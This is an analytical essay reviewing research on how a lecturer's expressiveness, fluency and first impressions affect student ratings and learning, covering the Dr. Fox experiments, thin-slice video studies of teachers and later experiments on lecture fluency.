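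Marsh adds that both halves of the crossover are partly built into the test and the rating form. The test had one question for each point in the full lecture, and the thin lecture covered only four of those points, so content was almost certain to affect the scores. Expressiveness was similarly bound to affect the total rating, because some items on the form asked about the manner that the actor was varying. Marsh argues that the informative results are the effects that were not built in, those of content on ratings and of expressiveness on test scores.

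This is a fair point about the direction of the effects, but it doesn't fully account for their size. Someone who wanted the total to reflect learning would not have chosen a form that produced so large a gap between two performances of the same script, yet universities did use totals from forms of this kind.

The Dr. Fox experimenters also varied other things, including students' personalities, the purpose of the evaluation, how strictly the lecturer marked and the lecturer's reputation. As far as Marsh could tell from incomplete reports, only reputation, of these, had a substantial effect on ratings. Students who had been led to believe that an instructor was effective rated the same short tape more favourably. This suggests that Dr. Fox's impressive fictitious biography accounted for some of the approval he received in 1973, but it was not essential, since students in 2014 still liked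 him without it.

### Whether expressiveness biases ratings

Everyone in this debate accepts that lively delivery raises ratings. They disagree about whether to call this effect a bias, in large part because they have different ideas of what a rating is for.

Marsh proposes that an outside influence counts as a bias only if it has a substantial causal effect on ratings and is relatively unrelated to other signs of effective teaching. Land and Combs recorded ten lectures that differed only in how often the speaker stumbled, repeated words or tangled a sentence. Both ratings and test scores rose steadily as the speech became clearer, so it would be strange to call the effect of clarity on ratings a bias. Marsh would treat expressiveness in the same way. If a lively lecturer teaches better, students are right to rate that lecturer higher.

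Some researchers prefer to define bias as the influence of anything the teacher cannot control. Marsh considers this a definition of unfairness, which is a separate matter. Students who are already interested in a subject probably learn more and give higher ratings, so those ratings are accurate, even though they are unfair to a colleague teaching a compulsory course to students with little interest in it. The definition also would not count the effect of generous marking as bias, because teachers control the marks they give, yet almost everyone regards giving generous marks in return for good ratings as corrupt. Expressiveness is also partly under teachers' control, since they can practise it.

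Ware and Williams warned that lecturers who master the Dr. Fox effect will tend to get favourable ratings however well they know their subject and however much their students learn. Knight described teaching as a relation among a teacher, some content and a student, and argued that ratings of the Dr. Fox kind capture the link between teacher and student but neglect the links between each of them and the content. In *Navigating student ratings of instruction* (1997), d'Apollonia and Abrami raise a similar concern, that enthusiastic instructors can get higher ratings although their manner makes no measurable contribution to learning. They still think ratings measure general teaching skill well.

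Suppose a promotion committee has to choose between two lively lecturers whose classes resemble those that saw the expressive tapes with 26 and 4 points. The committee sees average ratings of 58.0 and 53.9, so it would probably consider the lecturers equal and would not learn that one lecturer's students answered three more questions correctly. The ratings are not biased on Marsh's definition, because expressiveness helped both classes learn, but the committee has still missed the difference that matters, which is how much the students learned.

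Part of the difficulty is that the definition asks whether an influence affects learning as well as ratings, but not how much. In the 1974 study, expressiveness raised ratings by nearly twice as many standard deviations as it raised test scores, and the pooled studies suggest a wider gap. An influence that raises learning slightly and ratings a lot is not "unrelated" to effective teaching, but a total rating that gives it so much weight will still rank lecturers in the wrong order.

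Marsh recommends against using the total. A committee that saw separate scores for enthusiasm, knowledge and organisation could decide how much weight to give charm, and Marsh reports that administrators who receive results from his own questionnaire prefer them separated. If a single number is required, it should be a weighted average with weights chosen for the purpose. Marsh sees no sense in some researchers' practice of relying on totals while complaining that they are too sensitive to expressiveness.

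This is a good answer for students who had an incentive to learn, but a much weaker one for students who had none. Students without an incentive also rated the expressive actor higher on factors that had little to do with expressiveness, such as his knowledge, although he was reading the same script. Marsh himself suggests that an influence looks more like a bias when it affects all the factors instead of only the one it logically belongs to. By that standard, the ratings from students without an incentive were biased, even though expressiveness also raised their test scores.

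Ware, Williams and Spence preferred to add a direct measure of achievement to the ratings. This remedy is more robust because it doesn't depend on students being able to judge coverage. It is also harder to carry out, because teachers set different exams for different students, and comparing the results fairly is itself a research problem.

### What students compare a lecture with

Marsh's remark that four teaching points can seem reasonable to students with nothing to compare them with may also explain why content affects ratings so weakly. Marsh calls this missing standard a frame of reference, and suspects that even instructors and curriculum specialists might not notice the shortage of content. If Marsh is right, the weak effect is partly a product of the experiments.

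On this view, students didn't notice the missing content because they had no way to know it was missing, not because the delivery dazzled them. Spence's students, for example, filled in the rating form before they saw the test, so they rated the lecture without knowing which 26 facts it was expected to include.

The two explanations lead to different predictions, and Marsh suggests several ways to test his own. Students could compare a full lecture with a thin one, mark which test questions a lecture had covered, or judge it against a textbook chapter on the same material. They could also rate the lecture after the test, having been told that it was supposed to cover every question. Marsh predicts that ratings of content would be more accurate in each case. If charm blinds students to missing content, they should still overrate the thin, lively lecture even with the list of questions in front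 of them.

Students' lack of a standard for judging coverage cannot fully explain the ratings, though. The Illinois students who saw the flat lectures had no better standard than the others, yet they rated the 26-point version far above the other two. Either a dull delivery leaves people with nothing to attend to except the content, or these students were reacting to something that went with the content, such as the unrelated stories used as padding. An actor can make such stories entertaining if he is allowed to be funny, but they are presumably tedious in a monotone.

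A 1983 experiment by Leventhal, Turcotte, Abrami and Perry bears on part of Marsh's idea. Students saw two lectures by the same lecturer, each either good (full of content and expressive in delivery) or poor (thin in content and flat in delivery). They gave the second lecture a higher total rating after a poor first lecture than after a good one, which psychologists call a contrast effect.

Leventhal and colleagues' result confirms that ratings are relative, but not that comparison helps students notice thin content. The study deliberately changed content and expressiveness together, so students may have compared the two performances and ignored the facts in both. To tell which happened, a study would need to show the same students a full and a thin lecture with equally lively delivery.

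Comparing lectures can give students a better idea of what a lecture could have covered, but it can also create a contrast effect. A competent lecturer may get lower marks after a brilliant one than after a dull one, even if the words and delivery are the same.

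## Seconds of silent video that predicted end-of-term ratings

The Dr. Fox experiments varied how a lecturer delivered the same words. In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) removed the words by showing strangers a few seconds of silent video of teachers at work and asking for their impressions. These impressions agreed closely with the ratings that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester.

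A sample of behaviour this short is called a thin slice. In 1992 the same two researchers had published a meta-analysis concluding that people judge strangers surprisingly well from thin slices, but they could not tell how much of this accuracy came from the way the strangers moved and how much from their looks. Nearly all research on first impressions had also compared judgments with people's descriptions of themselves, which can be biased. Ratings of teachers came from other people and had practical consequences.

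### Thirteen college teachers

The first study used 13 graduate students who taught small undergraduate classes at a private university. A teaching centre had filmed them to give them feedback. From each tape of about an hour, Ambady and Rosenthal took three ten-second clips of the teacher alone, one each from the beginning, middle and end of the class. Nine untrained female undergraduates watched the 39 clips with the sound off and scored the teacher in each on 15 traits, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very"). Ambady and Rosenthal compared these scores with the average of two end-of-semester ratings by the teachers' own students, one of the class and one of the teacher's performance.

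The judges' average score across all 15 traits correlated .76 with the students' ratings. Marsh reported much weaker agreement among colleagues who visited the same teacher's classes.

Part of the difference comes from averaging. One judge's score contains a lot of personal quirk, which largely cancels out when nine judges' scores are averaged. Reliability measures how free scores are of this noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no noise. For the overall impression, reliability was .85 for the nine judges together and .36 for a single judge. A single judge's impression should therefore correlate with the students' ratings at about .76 × √(.36/.85), or roughly .5. Ambady and Rosenthal recommend averaging several judges instead of relying on one.

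The table shows some of the traits, with the matching correlations from their second study, in which a high-school principal rated the teachers.

| Trait | Reliability (nine judges, college) | Correlation with college students' ratings | Correlation with principal's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | .87 | .84 | .58 |
| Confident | .87 | .82 | .35 |
| Enthusiastic | .89 | .76 | .62 |
| Warm | .63 | .67 | .63 |
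| Competent | .70 | .56 | .47 |
| Honest | .60 | .32 | .42 |

The judges' scores for the 15 traits mostly reflected a single favourable or unfavourable impression of each teacher. Scores for different traits correlated at .67 on average, and one underlying factor accounted for 71% of the variance. The college column therefore does not show that students reward optimism and confidence more than competence.

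The judges agreed more about some traits than others, and low agreement weakens a trait's correlation with the end-of-term ratings. The standard correction is to divide each correlation by the square root of the trait's reliability. This raises optimistic to .90 and warm to .84, which nearly closes the gap between them. Competent rises only to .67 and honest to .41. The low correlation for honest is unsurprising because honesty is hard to see in a silent clip.

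Two other students counted specific behaviours, such as nods, smiles and frowns. Teachers who fidgeted with their hands got lower ratings from their students (r = −.70), but smiling was only weakly related to ratings (r = .20). General impressions predicted ratings better than most of these counts did. Ambady and Rosenthal suggest this is because a smile can be warm or condescending, and people can tell which from the context even if they cannot say how.

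### Looks, and the size of the sample

Two more judges rated each teacher's physical attractiveness from a still frame, and their scores correlated .32 with the students' ratings. To see whether attractiveness explained the main result, Ambady and Rosenthal calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of a relation that a third variable accounts for. Controlling for attractiveness lowered the correlation between the other judges' impressions and the students' ratings only from .76 to .74. Controlling for those impressions lowered the correlation between attractiveness and the students' ratings from .32 to .14.

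So good looks explain very little of the agreement, but other aspects of appearance might explain some of it. A silent clip also shows a teacher's sex, approximate age, clothes and often race, and the analysis adjusted for none of these.

Thirteen teachers are too few to show how strong the relation is. The usual way to find a 95% interval for a correlation *r* from *n* people is to convert it to

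*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For a correlation of .76, *z* is about 1.00, and with 13 teachers the standard error is .32. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives values of *z* from .38 to 1.62, which convert back to correlations from about .36 to .92. Impressions from the clips could therefore account for as little as 13% of the variance in the students' ratings or as much as 85%.

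The result is still good evidence of a positive relation, but the figures for single traits are much weaker evidence. The interval for competent runs from about .01 to .85, and the one for honest from −.28 to .74, so the order of the traits might well be different in another sample of 13 teachers.

The choice of teachers probably also made the correlation larger. Staff at the teaching centre picked the 13 to cover a fairly wide range of student ratings, which ran from 42% to 92% of the maximum. Correlations tend to be higher in such a group than in an ordinary one, where most people are near the middle. But the researchers did not see the students' ratings until they had collected all the judges' scores, so they could not have chosen clips to fit the result, even unconsciously.

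### A principal who gave only fours and fives

The second study repeated the procedure with 13 volunteers who taught at a private high school. The principal gave each teacher a single rating for overall effectiveness on a five-point scale. Eight new judges rated the silent clips, and their overall impressions correlated .68 with the principal's ratings, with a confidence interval from about .21 to .90. Attractiveness correlated slightly negatively with the principal's ratings (−.18), and controlling for it raised the main correlation to .73.

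The principal gave every teacher either a 4 or a 5. Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that this was because the school was selective and did not renew the contracts of teachers it considered unsatisfactory. The correlation therefore reflects only how differently the judges rated teachers the principal considered good and those she considered very good. Strangers could partly tell these groups apart from half a minute of silent video, which is impressive. But the study had no poor teachers, and it depended on one person's opinion of 13 colleagues. If the principal had changed her mind about one or two of them, the correlation could have changed considerably.

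The traits that correlated most strongly with ratings also differed. Supportive had the highest correlation with the principal's ratings (.74), while confident and dominant, which had been near the top in the college study, had correlations of only .35 and .27. A principal may value different things in a teacher than undergraduates do, or the difference may be chance, and two groups of 13 teachers are too small to tell which.

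### Six seconds of footage

For the third study, a research assistant who did not know the teachers' ratings cut the ten-second clips down to five seconds and to two seconds. Thirty-two new judges each rated one of the four resulting tapes. With the two-second clips, a judge saw each teacher for six seconds in total.

| Length of each clip | College teachers | High-school teachers |
|---|---|---|
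| 10 seconds | .76 | .68 |
| 5 seconds | .44 | .47 |
| 2 seconds | .71 | .31 |

Ambady and Rosenthal found no significant difference between the lengths and concluded that six seconds predicted ratings about as well as thirty. The data can't support that conclusion, because with 13 teachers in each group, a real decline could easily go undetected. Among the high-school teachers, the correlation fell with each reduction in length, as expected if less footage gives judges less information. Among the college teachers, two-second clips predicted ratings better than five-second ones, which surprised the researchers.

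Averaging all six results gives a correlation of .59. The significance test for this figure overstates the certainty because it treats the results as coming from six separate groups of teachers, when there were only two groups, each shown to judges in clips of three lengths. Counting each of the 26 teachers only once gives an interval from roughly .25 to .8. The average is still a fairer summary than the usually quoted .76, which is the highest of the six results.

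### Accurate by what standard?

Ambady and Rosenthal describe the strangers' judgments as accurate, meaning that the judges agreed with one another and that their impressions matched a criterion of practical importance. But that criterion was also a set of opinions about the same teachers. Nobody measured whether students learned more from the teachers who made a better impression.

The researchers wrote that student achievement, adjusted for ability, might be the best criterion of effective teaching but was very difficult to obtain, and they urged later researchers to use it. They relied instead on evidence, disputed by other researchers, that student ratings correlate with learning in real courses.

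Even if that evidence is sound, it does not show that the clips predict learning. Suppose that ratings correlate .76 with impressions from silent clips and .4 with learning. The correlation between clips and learning must then lie between

(.76 × .4) ± √[(1 − .76²)(1 − .4²)],

which works out at −.29 to .90. The clips might predict learning extremely well, or the teachers who look best might teach slightly less than the others. The part of the ratings that the clips predict need not be the part that has anything to do with learning.

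One explanation for the agreement is that a teacher's manner reveals real skill. A well-prepared teacher who knows the subject has little reason to fidget or stare at the floor, and one who cares about students may show it in posture and expression. Ambady and Rosenthal lean towards this explanation, arguing that if strangers and long-term students reach the same view, the teacher must be communicating "some stable quality". Manner may also be part of the skill, since expressive delivery raised test scores in some of the Dr. Fox experiments.

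The other explanation, which Merritt accepts, is that students who have spent a whole semester with a teacher still base much of their rating on the smile and confident stance that a stranger notices at once. Merritt adds that because physiology, culture and habit shape nonverbal behaviour, race and gender can influence ratings through it. Controlling for attractiveness does not address this concern.

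The stability that Ambady and Rosenthal point to doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because a pleasant face is stable too. The traits don't help either, because a good teacher and a showman would probably both look confident and enthusiastic.

A third possibility is that the students partly shaped the teacher's manner. The students who rated each college teacher were in the class that the teaching centre had filmed. A teacher with a friendly, talkative class may look relaxed and cheerful because the class is going well, and the same students may then give high ratings.

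### What the teacher was doing in the clip

Ambady and Rosenthal chose clips by when they occurred in the class and whether the teacher was alone in the picture, not by what the teacher was doing. Elisha Babad, who later replayed the Dr. Fox film to new audiences, worked with Dinah Avni-Babad and Rosenthal to find out whether the teacher's activity matters.

In *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal (2004) filmed the professors of 67 courses in four situations: the first class session, lecturing, interacting with students and talking about the course. Judges rated nine-second clips that gave them no information about the content. Professors who made a good impression while lecturing got higher ratings on the parts of the questionnaire about the instructor, but those who made a good impression while interacting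 with students got lower ratings.

The researchers tentatively suggest that students gave lower ratings to difficult courses, and that professors may have made more effort with students in those courses. If so, the judges noticed a real virtue in the professors, but students gave lower ratings because the course was hard. That would make the ratings a questionable standard of accuracy. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the study did not test it.

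*Teachers' Brief Nonverbal Behaviors in Defined Instructional Situations Can Predict Students' Evaluations* (Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal, 2003), an earlier study of high-school teachers, found almost the reverse. Teachers who made a good impression while interacting with students or disciplining the class got higher ratings from their students, but those who did so while teaching from the front of the room got lower ones. Behaviour while using the board or dealing with administration was unrelated to ratings.

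These reversals count against the simplest version of each explanation. If students and strangers just liked the same charming people, good impressions should predict high ratings whatever the teacher was doing. A generally skilled teacher should presumably make a good impression both lecturing and answering questions. Students seem to judge particular parts of a teacher's job and weigh them differently at school and at university.

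The strongest negative relation in the high-school study involved teachers who behaved differently towards high and low achievers. Students resented this, and their anger strongly predicted their ratings. The silent clips captured this unequal treatment in the teachers' manner. It matters to students regardless of its effect on their learning, so marking a teacher down for it is not superficial.

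*Who sees the most?* (Begrich, Fauth and Kunter, 2020) describes a 2005 study by Babad in which strangers watched ten-second clips of teachers talking to the whole class. The strangers' ratings predicted how unequally the teachers' own students thought the teachers treated high and low achievers, but only when the strangers were students themselves.

### Checking first impressions against pupils' progress

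In 2011 Michael Strong, John Gargani and Özge Hacıfazlıoğlu replaced the ratings with a measure of learning. They used value-added scores, which estimate how much more or less a teacher's pupils gained on standardised tests than other information about the pupils would predict. They showed judges videos of teachers with high and low scores and asked which were which.

In the experiments that Gargani and Strong (2014) summarise in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper?*, judges from a variety of backgrounds used either their intuition or an established observation instrument. They tended to agree about which teachers were effective, but did no better than chance at identifying them.

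According to the education researcher Robert Coe, the judges were school principals and vice-principals, teachers and members of the public, and the education experts did no better than the others. He says that training in CLASS, a scheme for scoring classroom interaction, helped a bit, which is slightly more encouraging than Gargani and Strong's summary.

Hallahan (2021), in *Are teacher observations worth the bother?*, describes one of the experiments, in which 165 administrators watched clips of eight teachers, four with above-average results and four with below-average results. On average, they classified 3.85 teachers correctly, while guessing would have given four. That difference is too small to mean anything, though Hallahan remarks that tossing a coin would have been more accurate.

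Judges would be expected to agree with one another without being accurate if they shared a taste in teachers that had little to do with teaching. Gargani and Strong drew a similar conclusion and suspected that "irrelevant personal preferences" bias judgments of teachers whatever the judge's background. But the experiment, like Ambady and Rosenthal's, included too few teachers. It had only eight, and using 165 judges does not make up for that. If one ineffective teacher happened to be very charming, nearly all the judges would misjudge that teacher. A different eight teachers might have produced a noticeably better or worse score.

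A larger project had similar results. In *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics* (2013), expert observers of mathematics teaching watched videos of lessons and tried to tell teachers with high value-added scores from those with low scores. The project drew on data from 250 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in four large American school districts. In preliminary analyses, a teacher's rank was often not obvious to the experts. The difficulty therefore isn't confined to snap judgments by amateurs, though some of the mismatch may come from errors in the value-added scores.

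Gargani and Strong responded by designing a short checklist, RATE, to help observers look past their preferences. Its latest version has six items, including the lesson's objective, the teacher's questions, how clearly the teacher presents concepts and how well pupils understand. Observers train for about four hours, then score 20 minutes of a lesson.

Their first test of an earlier, longer version used two undergraduates with no teaching experience, who watched complete lessons by six teachers. Judges in the 2011 experiments had seen short clips of the same lessons. The undergraduates correctly identified the four high scorers and two low scorers. There are 15 ways to choose two teachers out of six, so blind guessing would succeed one time in 15, or about 7%, which makes the result encouraging but not conclusive.

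It also leaves open what helped, since the undergraduates had longer videos, a checklist and training, and the judges in the unaided conditions had none of these. The checklist's focus is still informative, because most of its items concern what the teacher and pupils are doing with the material, and none covers whether the teacher seems warm or confident.

### Thirty seconds that did predict learning

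First impressions sometimes correlate with measures other than opinions. Begrich and colleagues cite a study in which strangers rated people's intelligence from videos that averaged four minutes, and the ratings correlated .41 and .53 with scores on two intelligence tests.

Begrich and colleagues then tested whether much shorter clips of teaching could predict what pupils learned. They used videos of 23 German primary-school classes, with 431 pupils aged about nine, all taught the same unit on why things float or sink. The pupils took tests before and after the unit, and the researchers adjusted the second test's results for first-test scores, intelligence and general knowledge of science.

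From each video they took three ten-second clips, chosen at random from the three parts of the lesson. Nine psychology students, nine eighth-graders from a secondary school, and nine researchers who studied teaching watched the clips. Each person rated how well the teacher got pupils to think ("cognitive activation"), how well the teacher managed the class, and how supportive the teacher was. Unlike Ambady and Rosenthal, Begrich and colleagues do not report turning the sound off, so these ratings may reflect more than the teachers' nonverbal manner.

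The table gives standardised regression weights, with standard errors in brackets. A weight of .5 means that, after the adjustments, a class whose clips were rated one standard deviation higher scored half a standard deviation higher on the final test.

| Judges | Getting pupils to think | Managing the class | Supporting pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | .37 (.21) | .49 (.20) | .32 (.23) |
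| Eighth-graders | .40 (.15) | .39 (.17) | .49 (.14) |
| Researchers | .33 (.13) | .65 (.15) | .36 (.20) |

All nine weights are positive, and eight passed the team's one-tailed significance test, which looked only for a positive relation and so set a lower bar than a two-tailed test. The psychology students' ratings of how well teachers got pupils to think and the researchers' ratings of support would also fail a two-tailed test. The standard errors are large, so the differences between the groups of judges are uncertain. The ratings accounted for between 10% and 42% of the differences in test scores between classes, a range that doesn't cover differences among pupils within a class.

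This is much better evidence for the view that a teacher's manner reveals skill than anything in the 1993 studies, because the ratings were checked against what pupils knew. It does not prove that judges saw only skill. In 2017 the same group had found that ratings of thin slices correlated strongly with teachers' attractiveness and personality. The three scores were also hard to separate. They correlated at .54 to .87 within each group of judges, compared with .28 to .67 for trained observers who watched whole lessons.

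Other work by the group suggests that the judges do make some distinctions. In *At a first glance*, Begrich, Kuger and colleagues (2021) used the method in two further studies of secondary-school mathematics and English lessons, and the ratings separated into the three expected aspects.

Begrich and colleagues also tested whether the judges were reacting only to personality. If they were, experts on teaching and school pupils should do no better than psychology students. When the team analysed all three groups' ratings together, the experts' ratings of classroom management added something that the others lacked, and so did the eighth-graders' ratings of support. The team had predicted the eighth-graders' advantage, because children depend on supportive teachers and learn to spot them. But it had expected the experts to excel at judging whether pupils were thinking, and no group to have an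 advantage in judging classroom management. Only one of the two advantages was predicted, and each group had nine people, so this is modest evidence that the judges were reacting to more than personality.

The researchers' ratings of classroom management have the largest weight in the table, but one of the two questions behind them was whether interruptions were rare. Some classes are better behaved for reasons unrelated to their current teacher, and well-behaved classes probably learn more. The adjustments covered what pupils knew and how intelligent they were, but not how they behaved, so some of the judges' success may have come from noticing how well behaved the pupils were.

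Several differences favoured the German judges, who succeeded where the American ones failed. They saw 23 teachers instead of eight, and the analysis used their averaged ratings instead of each judge's number of correct guesses. All the teachers were covering the same topic, which made them easier to compare, as Begrich and colleagues acknowledge. The test covered the unit shown in the video, whereas a value-added score depends on a whole year's teaching. The two results are compatible if observers can learn something from half a minute of video about how a particular lesson is going but little about which teachers raise test scores over a year.

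Begrich and colleagues do not recommend using thin slices to judge individual teachers. They think the method might help researchers who need cheap ratings of many classes, or help schools find teachers who need a closer look. They want more evidence first, even for those purposes.

### Scripted lessons

Studies of real classrooms cannot fully separate a good first impression from a good lesson, because the same teacher supplies both. *No Second Chance to Make a First Impression* used scripted lessons to study the two separately. In two experiments with college students, lesson quality had the strongest influence on students' learning of both facts and concepts. Students' ratings of the instructor depended on both lesson quality and first impressions.

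So first impressions do affect ratings, and they probably explain part of the agreement between strangers and students in 1993. But the students' ratings also reflected the quality of the lesson. As with the Dr. Fox tapes, the size of each effect in an experiment does not show how much it matters among real teachers. If a university's teachers all give fairly good lessons but differ greatly in charm, first impressions could account for most of the differences in their ratings, even though the quality of a lesson matters more for learning.

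## Fluent and halting lecturers: what students think they learned and what they did

Real teachers differ in skill, charm and looks, but one lecturer can deliver the same script well and then badly. Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney tried this in 2013 with a 65-second explanation of why calico cats are almost always female. In the smooth version, the instructor stood upright, faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the halting version, she hunched over a desk, read from her notes, stumbled and paused awkwardly.

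Students gave the smooth lecturer an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 and the halting one 1.5. Those who saw the smooth video also predicted that they would recall about twice as much as they later did, while those who saw the halting video predicted their recall fairly accurately. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they recalled. In a second experiment, students were given a written script to study before the test, and which video they had seen made no reliable difference to how long they studied or how much they recalled.

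The first experiment is a better example of educational seduction than anything in the Dr. Fox studies. Unlike the students in 2014 who said that Dr. Fox's nonsense had taught them nothing, these students heard a lecture that made sense, so they had no obvious sign that they had learned less than they thought.

In 2016 Carpenter and colleagues pointed out several limits of this experiment. The explanation lasted only a minute, so anybody could pay attention to it, and it contained only ten simple ideas. The instructor was also the only thing on the screen, so students had little else to base their predictions on.

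### The same lecture in five experiments

To get closer to a real class, Carpenter and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell a signal from background noise. Only the voice differed between versions, and students never saw the lecturer. The team ran the experiment three times, testing students immediately, after ten minutes or the next day.

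Witherby and Carpenter's 2022 paper, *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, reused the recordings with students who watched on their own computers, wherever they chose. Witherby and Carpenter expected students to learn less from the halting lecture in this setting, because a bored student at home can easily stop paying attention. In the second of two experiments, half the students saw faded slides, which had no reliable effect on test scores, predictions or ratings of the instructor.

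The table gives the average for the smooth lecture and then for the halting one.

| Setting and time of test | Students | Effectiveness (1–5) | Felt they had learned (1–5) | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, at once | 70 | 3.7, 2.6 | 2.8, 2.6 | 62%, 62% | 66%, 65% |
| Laboratory, after 10 minutes | 102 | 3.1, 2.5 | 2.3, 2.2 | 44%, 48% | 56%, 62% |
| Laboratory, next day | 91 | 3.8, 2.7 | 3.3, 2.8 | 63%, 57% | 60%, 52% |
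| Online, at once | 112 | 3.4, 2.8 | 2.7, 2.2 | 53%, 48% | 61%, 54% |
| Online, slides faded for half | 214 | 3.5, 2.8 | 2.8, 2.4 | 54%, 52% | 56%, 55% |

The smooth lecturer got reliably higher ratings in every experiment, by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. Test scores differed significantly only in the experiment that tested students the next day. Another experiment with a next-day test, described below, found no such difference, which is evidence against the idea that students forget a halting lecture faster.

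Students who saw the smooth lecture scored about 1.6 percentage points higher on average across the five comparisons, with more weight given to the more precise ones (95% interval about −2 to 5). In the 1974 Dr. Fox experiment, expressive delivery raised test scores by about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be roughly 14 points here. These data rule out a gain that large for this lecture, but not a gain of a few points.

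Another team that included Carpenter used a 31-minute lecture on how people measure, store and transmit information. The instructor either gestured, moved about and varied his voice, or hunched over a podium and read in a monotone. Students rated the lively version higher and thought they had learned more from it, but they scored no better on a test, either immediately or a day later. Both versions appear to have taught something, since both groups did significantly better than fifteen people who took the test without seeing the lecture.

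Students seem to work equally hard under fluent and halting lecturers. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* describes an experiment in which a smooth delivery raised students' estimates of what they had learned but did not change their test scores or the quantity or quality of their notes.

### Feeling that one has learned and predicting a score

The table contains two measures of what students believed. Students who heard the smooth voice rated how well they had learned the material higher than the other group did in all five experiments, and the difference was significant in three. The scores they predicted did not differ reliably from the other group's in any experiment.

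Witherby and Carpenter suggest that students see predicting a test score and rating their learning as different questions. Predicting a percentage makes people think about a test, whereas rating on a five-point scale is closer to giving an impression. The order of the questions may matter too. Students predicted their scores straight after the lecture, then rated the instructor's organisation, preparation, knowledge and effectiveness, and only then rated how well they had learned. Those four ratings, made on the same scale, may have influenced the last one. The experiments did not reverse the order to test this, but it would be easy to do.

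Smooth delivery raised ratings of things it should not have affected. Online students rated the sound quality of the smooth recording 82 out of 100 and that of the halting one 71, though the researchers had not changed the audio quality. They also judged the smooth lecturer more knowledgeable, though the same person read the same script in both versions.

The evidence for educational seduction depends a good deal on how students are asked to judge their learning. There is fairly consistent evidence that smooth delivery makes students feel better taught, but only patchy evidence that it makes them expect a higher mark.

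### How ease can pass for knowledge

The usual explanation is that people cannot inspect their own memories directly, so they judge whether they know something from cues such as how easily they took it in. Ease is often a good cue, because people find it easy to follow what they already half understand. But a smooth lecturer also makes an explanation feel easy, because listeners rarely have to wait, backtrack or guess at a word, and they mistake that ease for their own understanding. They then predict that they will remember more, but their recall doesn't improve, because it depends on other things, such as how much they thought about the material and whether they went back to it.

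Simpler materials produce the same pattern. Carpenter and colleagues review experiments in which people expected larger type to help them remember words, or pictures to help them remember foreign vocabulary, but neither did. Students who repeat something several times in one sitting, which feels easier, are more confident than students who space the repetitions out, but they remember less in the long run.

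An accent can have a similar effect. In a five-minute online lesson by Sanchez and Khan, students scored the same whether the narrator was a native English speaker or had a Mandarin accent. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students’ Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* (2016) reports that they still believed they had learned more from the native speaker and judged that speaker the better teacher.

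Students may instead be relying on a belief that competent people both speak well and teach well, rather than on any feeling of ease. Carpenter and colleagues think this likely for lectures, and none of the experiments above measured how easy students found the lecture while they were listening. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) reports two experiments that count mildly against this explanation. Researchers told students beforehand that the lecturer was experienced or inexperienced. Smooth delivery raised students' estimates of their learning, but the description made no significant difference. If students were reasoning from general beliefs about competence, the lecturer's experience should have affected their estimates too.

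On either account, the effect should be strongest in students who judge their learning by the lecturer. In the next-day experiment, Carpenter and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on. More than half strongly endorsed the material, and more than half strongly endorsed their own ability to learn. Only 27% of the smooth group and 45% of the halting group strongly endorsed the instructor. Among those who did, the smooth lecturer's students overestimated their scores by a wide margin, while the halting lecturer's students did not.

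This would explain why predictions rose in the 2013 study, when students had only a woman and her notes to look at, and hardly changed when they had 22 minutes of difficult slides. The evidence is thin, though, because only 12 students in the smooth group relied on the instructor and the result was barely significant. Students also chose their own basis for judging, so those who relied on the instructor may have been more overconfident to begin with.

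### When the smooth lecturer taught more

Miko Wilford, one of the 2013 team, later led an attempt to repeat that study and got different results. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which people watched a smooth or a halting lecturer, predicted their recall, wrote down what they remembered, and then did the same with a second video. The smooth lecturer generally raised predictions for both videos, so taking a test after the first did not stop the delivery from swaying predictions for the second. But the smooth lecturer also improved recall, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified.

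In *Gender Bias Interacts With Instructor Disfluency to Negatively Affect Student Evaluations*, LaPaglia, Miller and Protexter (2022) also found that students learned more from fluent delivery. They showed 72 students a six-minute narrated slideshow about cocoa production. Students who heard the smooth version scored 7.4 out of 10 on a quiz, against 6.5 for the halting one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The two groups' predicted scores hardly differed (74% and 70%). This is the reverse of the 2013 result, in which delivery affected how much students thought they had learned but not how much they did learn.

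LaPaglia and colleagues attribute this to the type of fault. They argue that earlier experiments relied on visible faults such as slouching, whereas theirs were audible and disrupted the message. That does not explain the 22-minute lecture, whose faults were entirely audible. A likelier reason is that the halting cocoa lecturer also rushed, coughed into the microphone and kept skipping slides and going back to them, which made the lecture harder to follow and so harder to remember. Land and Combs had likewise found that scores fell as a speaker's sentences became more tangled. Some of what researchers call fluency is clarity, which helps people learn.

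(The ratings in this study also depended on who was speaking. Students rated a man and a woman alike when they spoke smoothly, but rated the woman lower when both were halting, though quiz scores did not differ reliably by the speaker's sex. Each of the four groups had only 18 students.)

Studies from the Dr. Fox era also had mixed results on gains from expressive delivery, so they don't contrast clearly with the null results. Besides the null result of 1976, the review by Carpenter and colleagues lists a gain of about 10% in Williams and Ware's 1977 study and no significant gain in two studies from 1979.

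Lecture length does not explain which researchers found a gain. Researchers found no gain with lectures of 65 seconds or 31 minutes, but did find one with a 6-minute lecture and with the 1974 tapes, which ran about 20 minutes. The strength of the manipulation does not explain it either, if the gap in ratings is a fair measure of strength. The cocoa speakers' ratings differed by more than two standard deviations, and their students' scores differed too. In 2013 the gap in ratings was even wider in points, but recall did not differ.

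Marsh and Ware found that expressiveness raised test scores when students had no reward to work for. Students in the fluency experiments earned course credit whatever they scored, but for the most part they did not learn more from the more fluent speaker. They may have listened anyway because they knew a test was coming.

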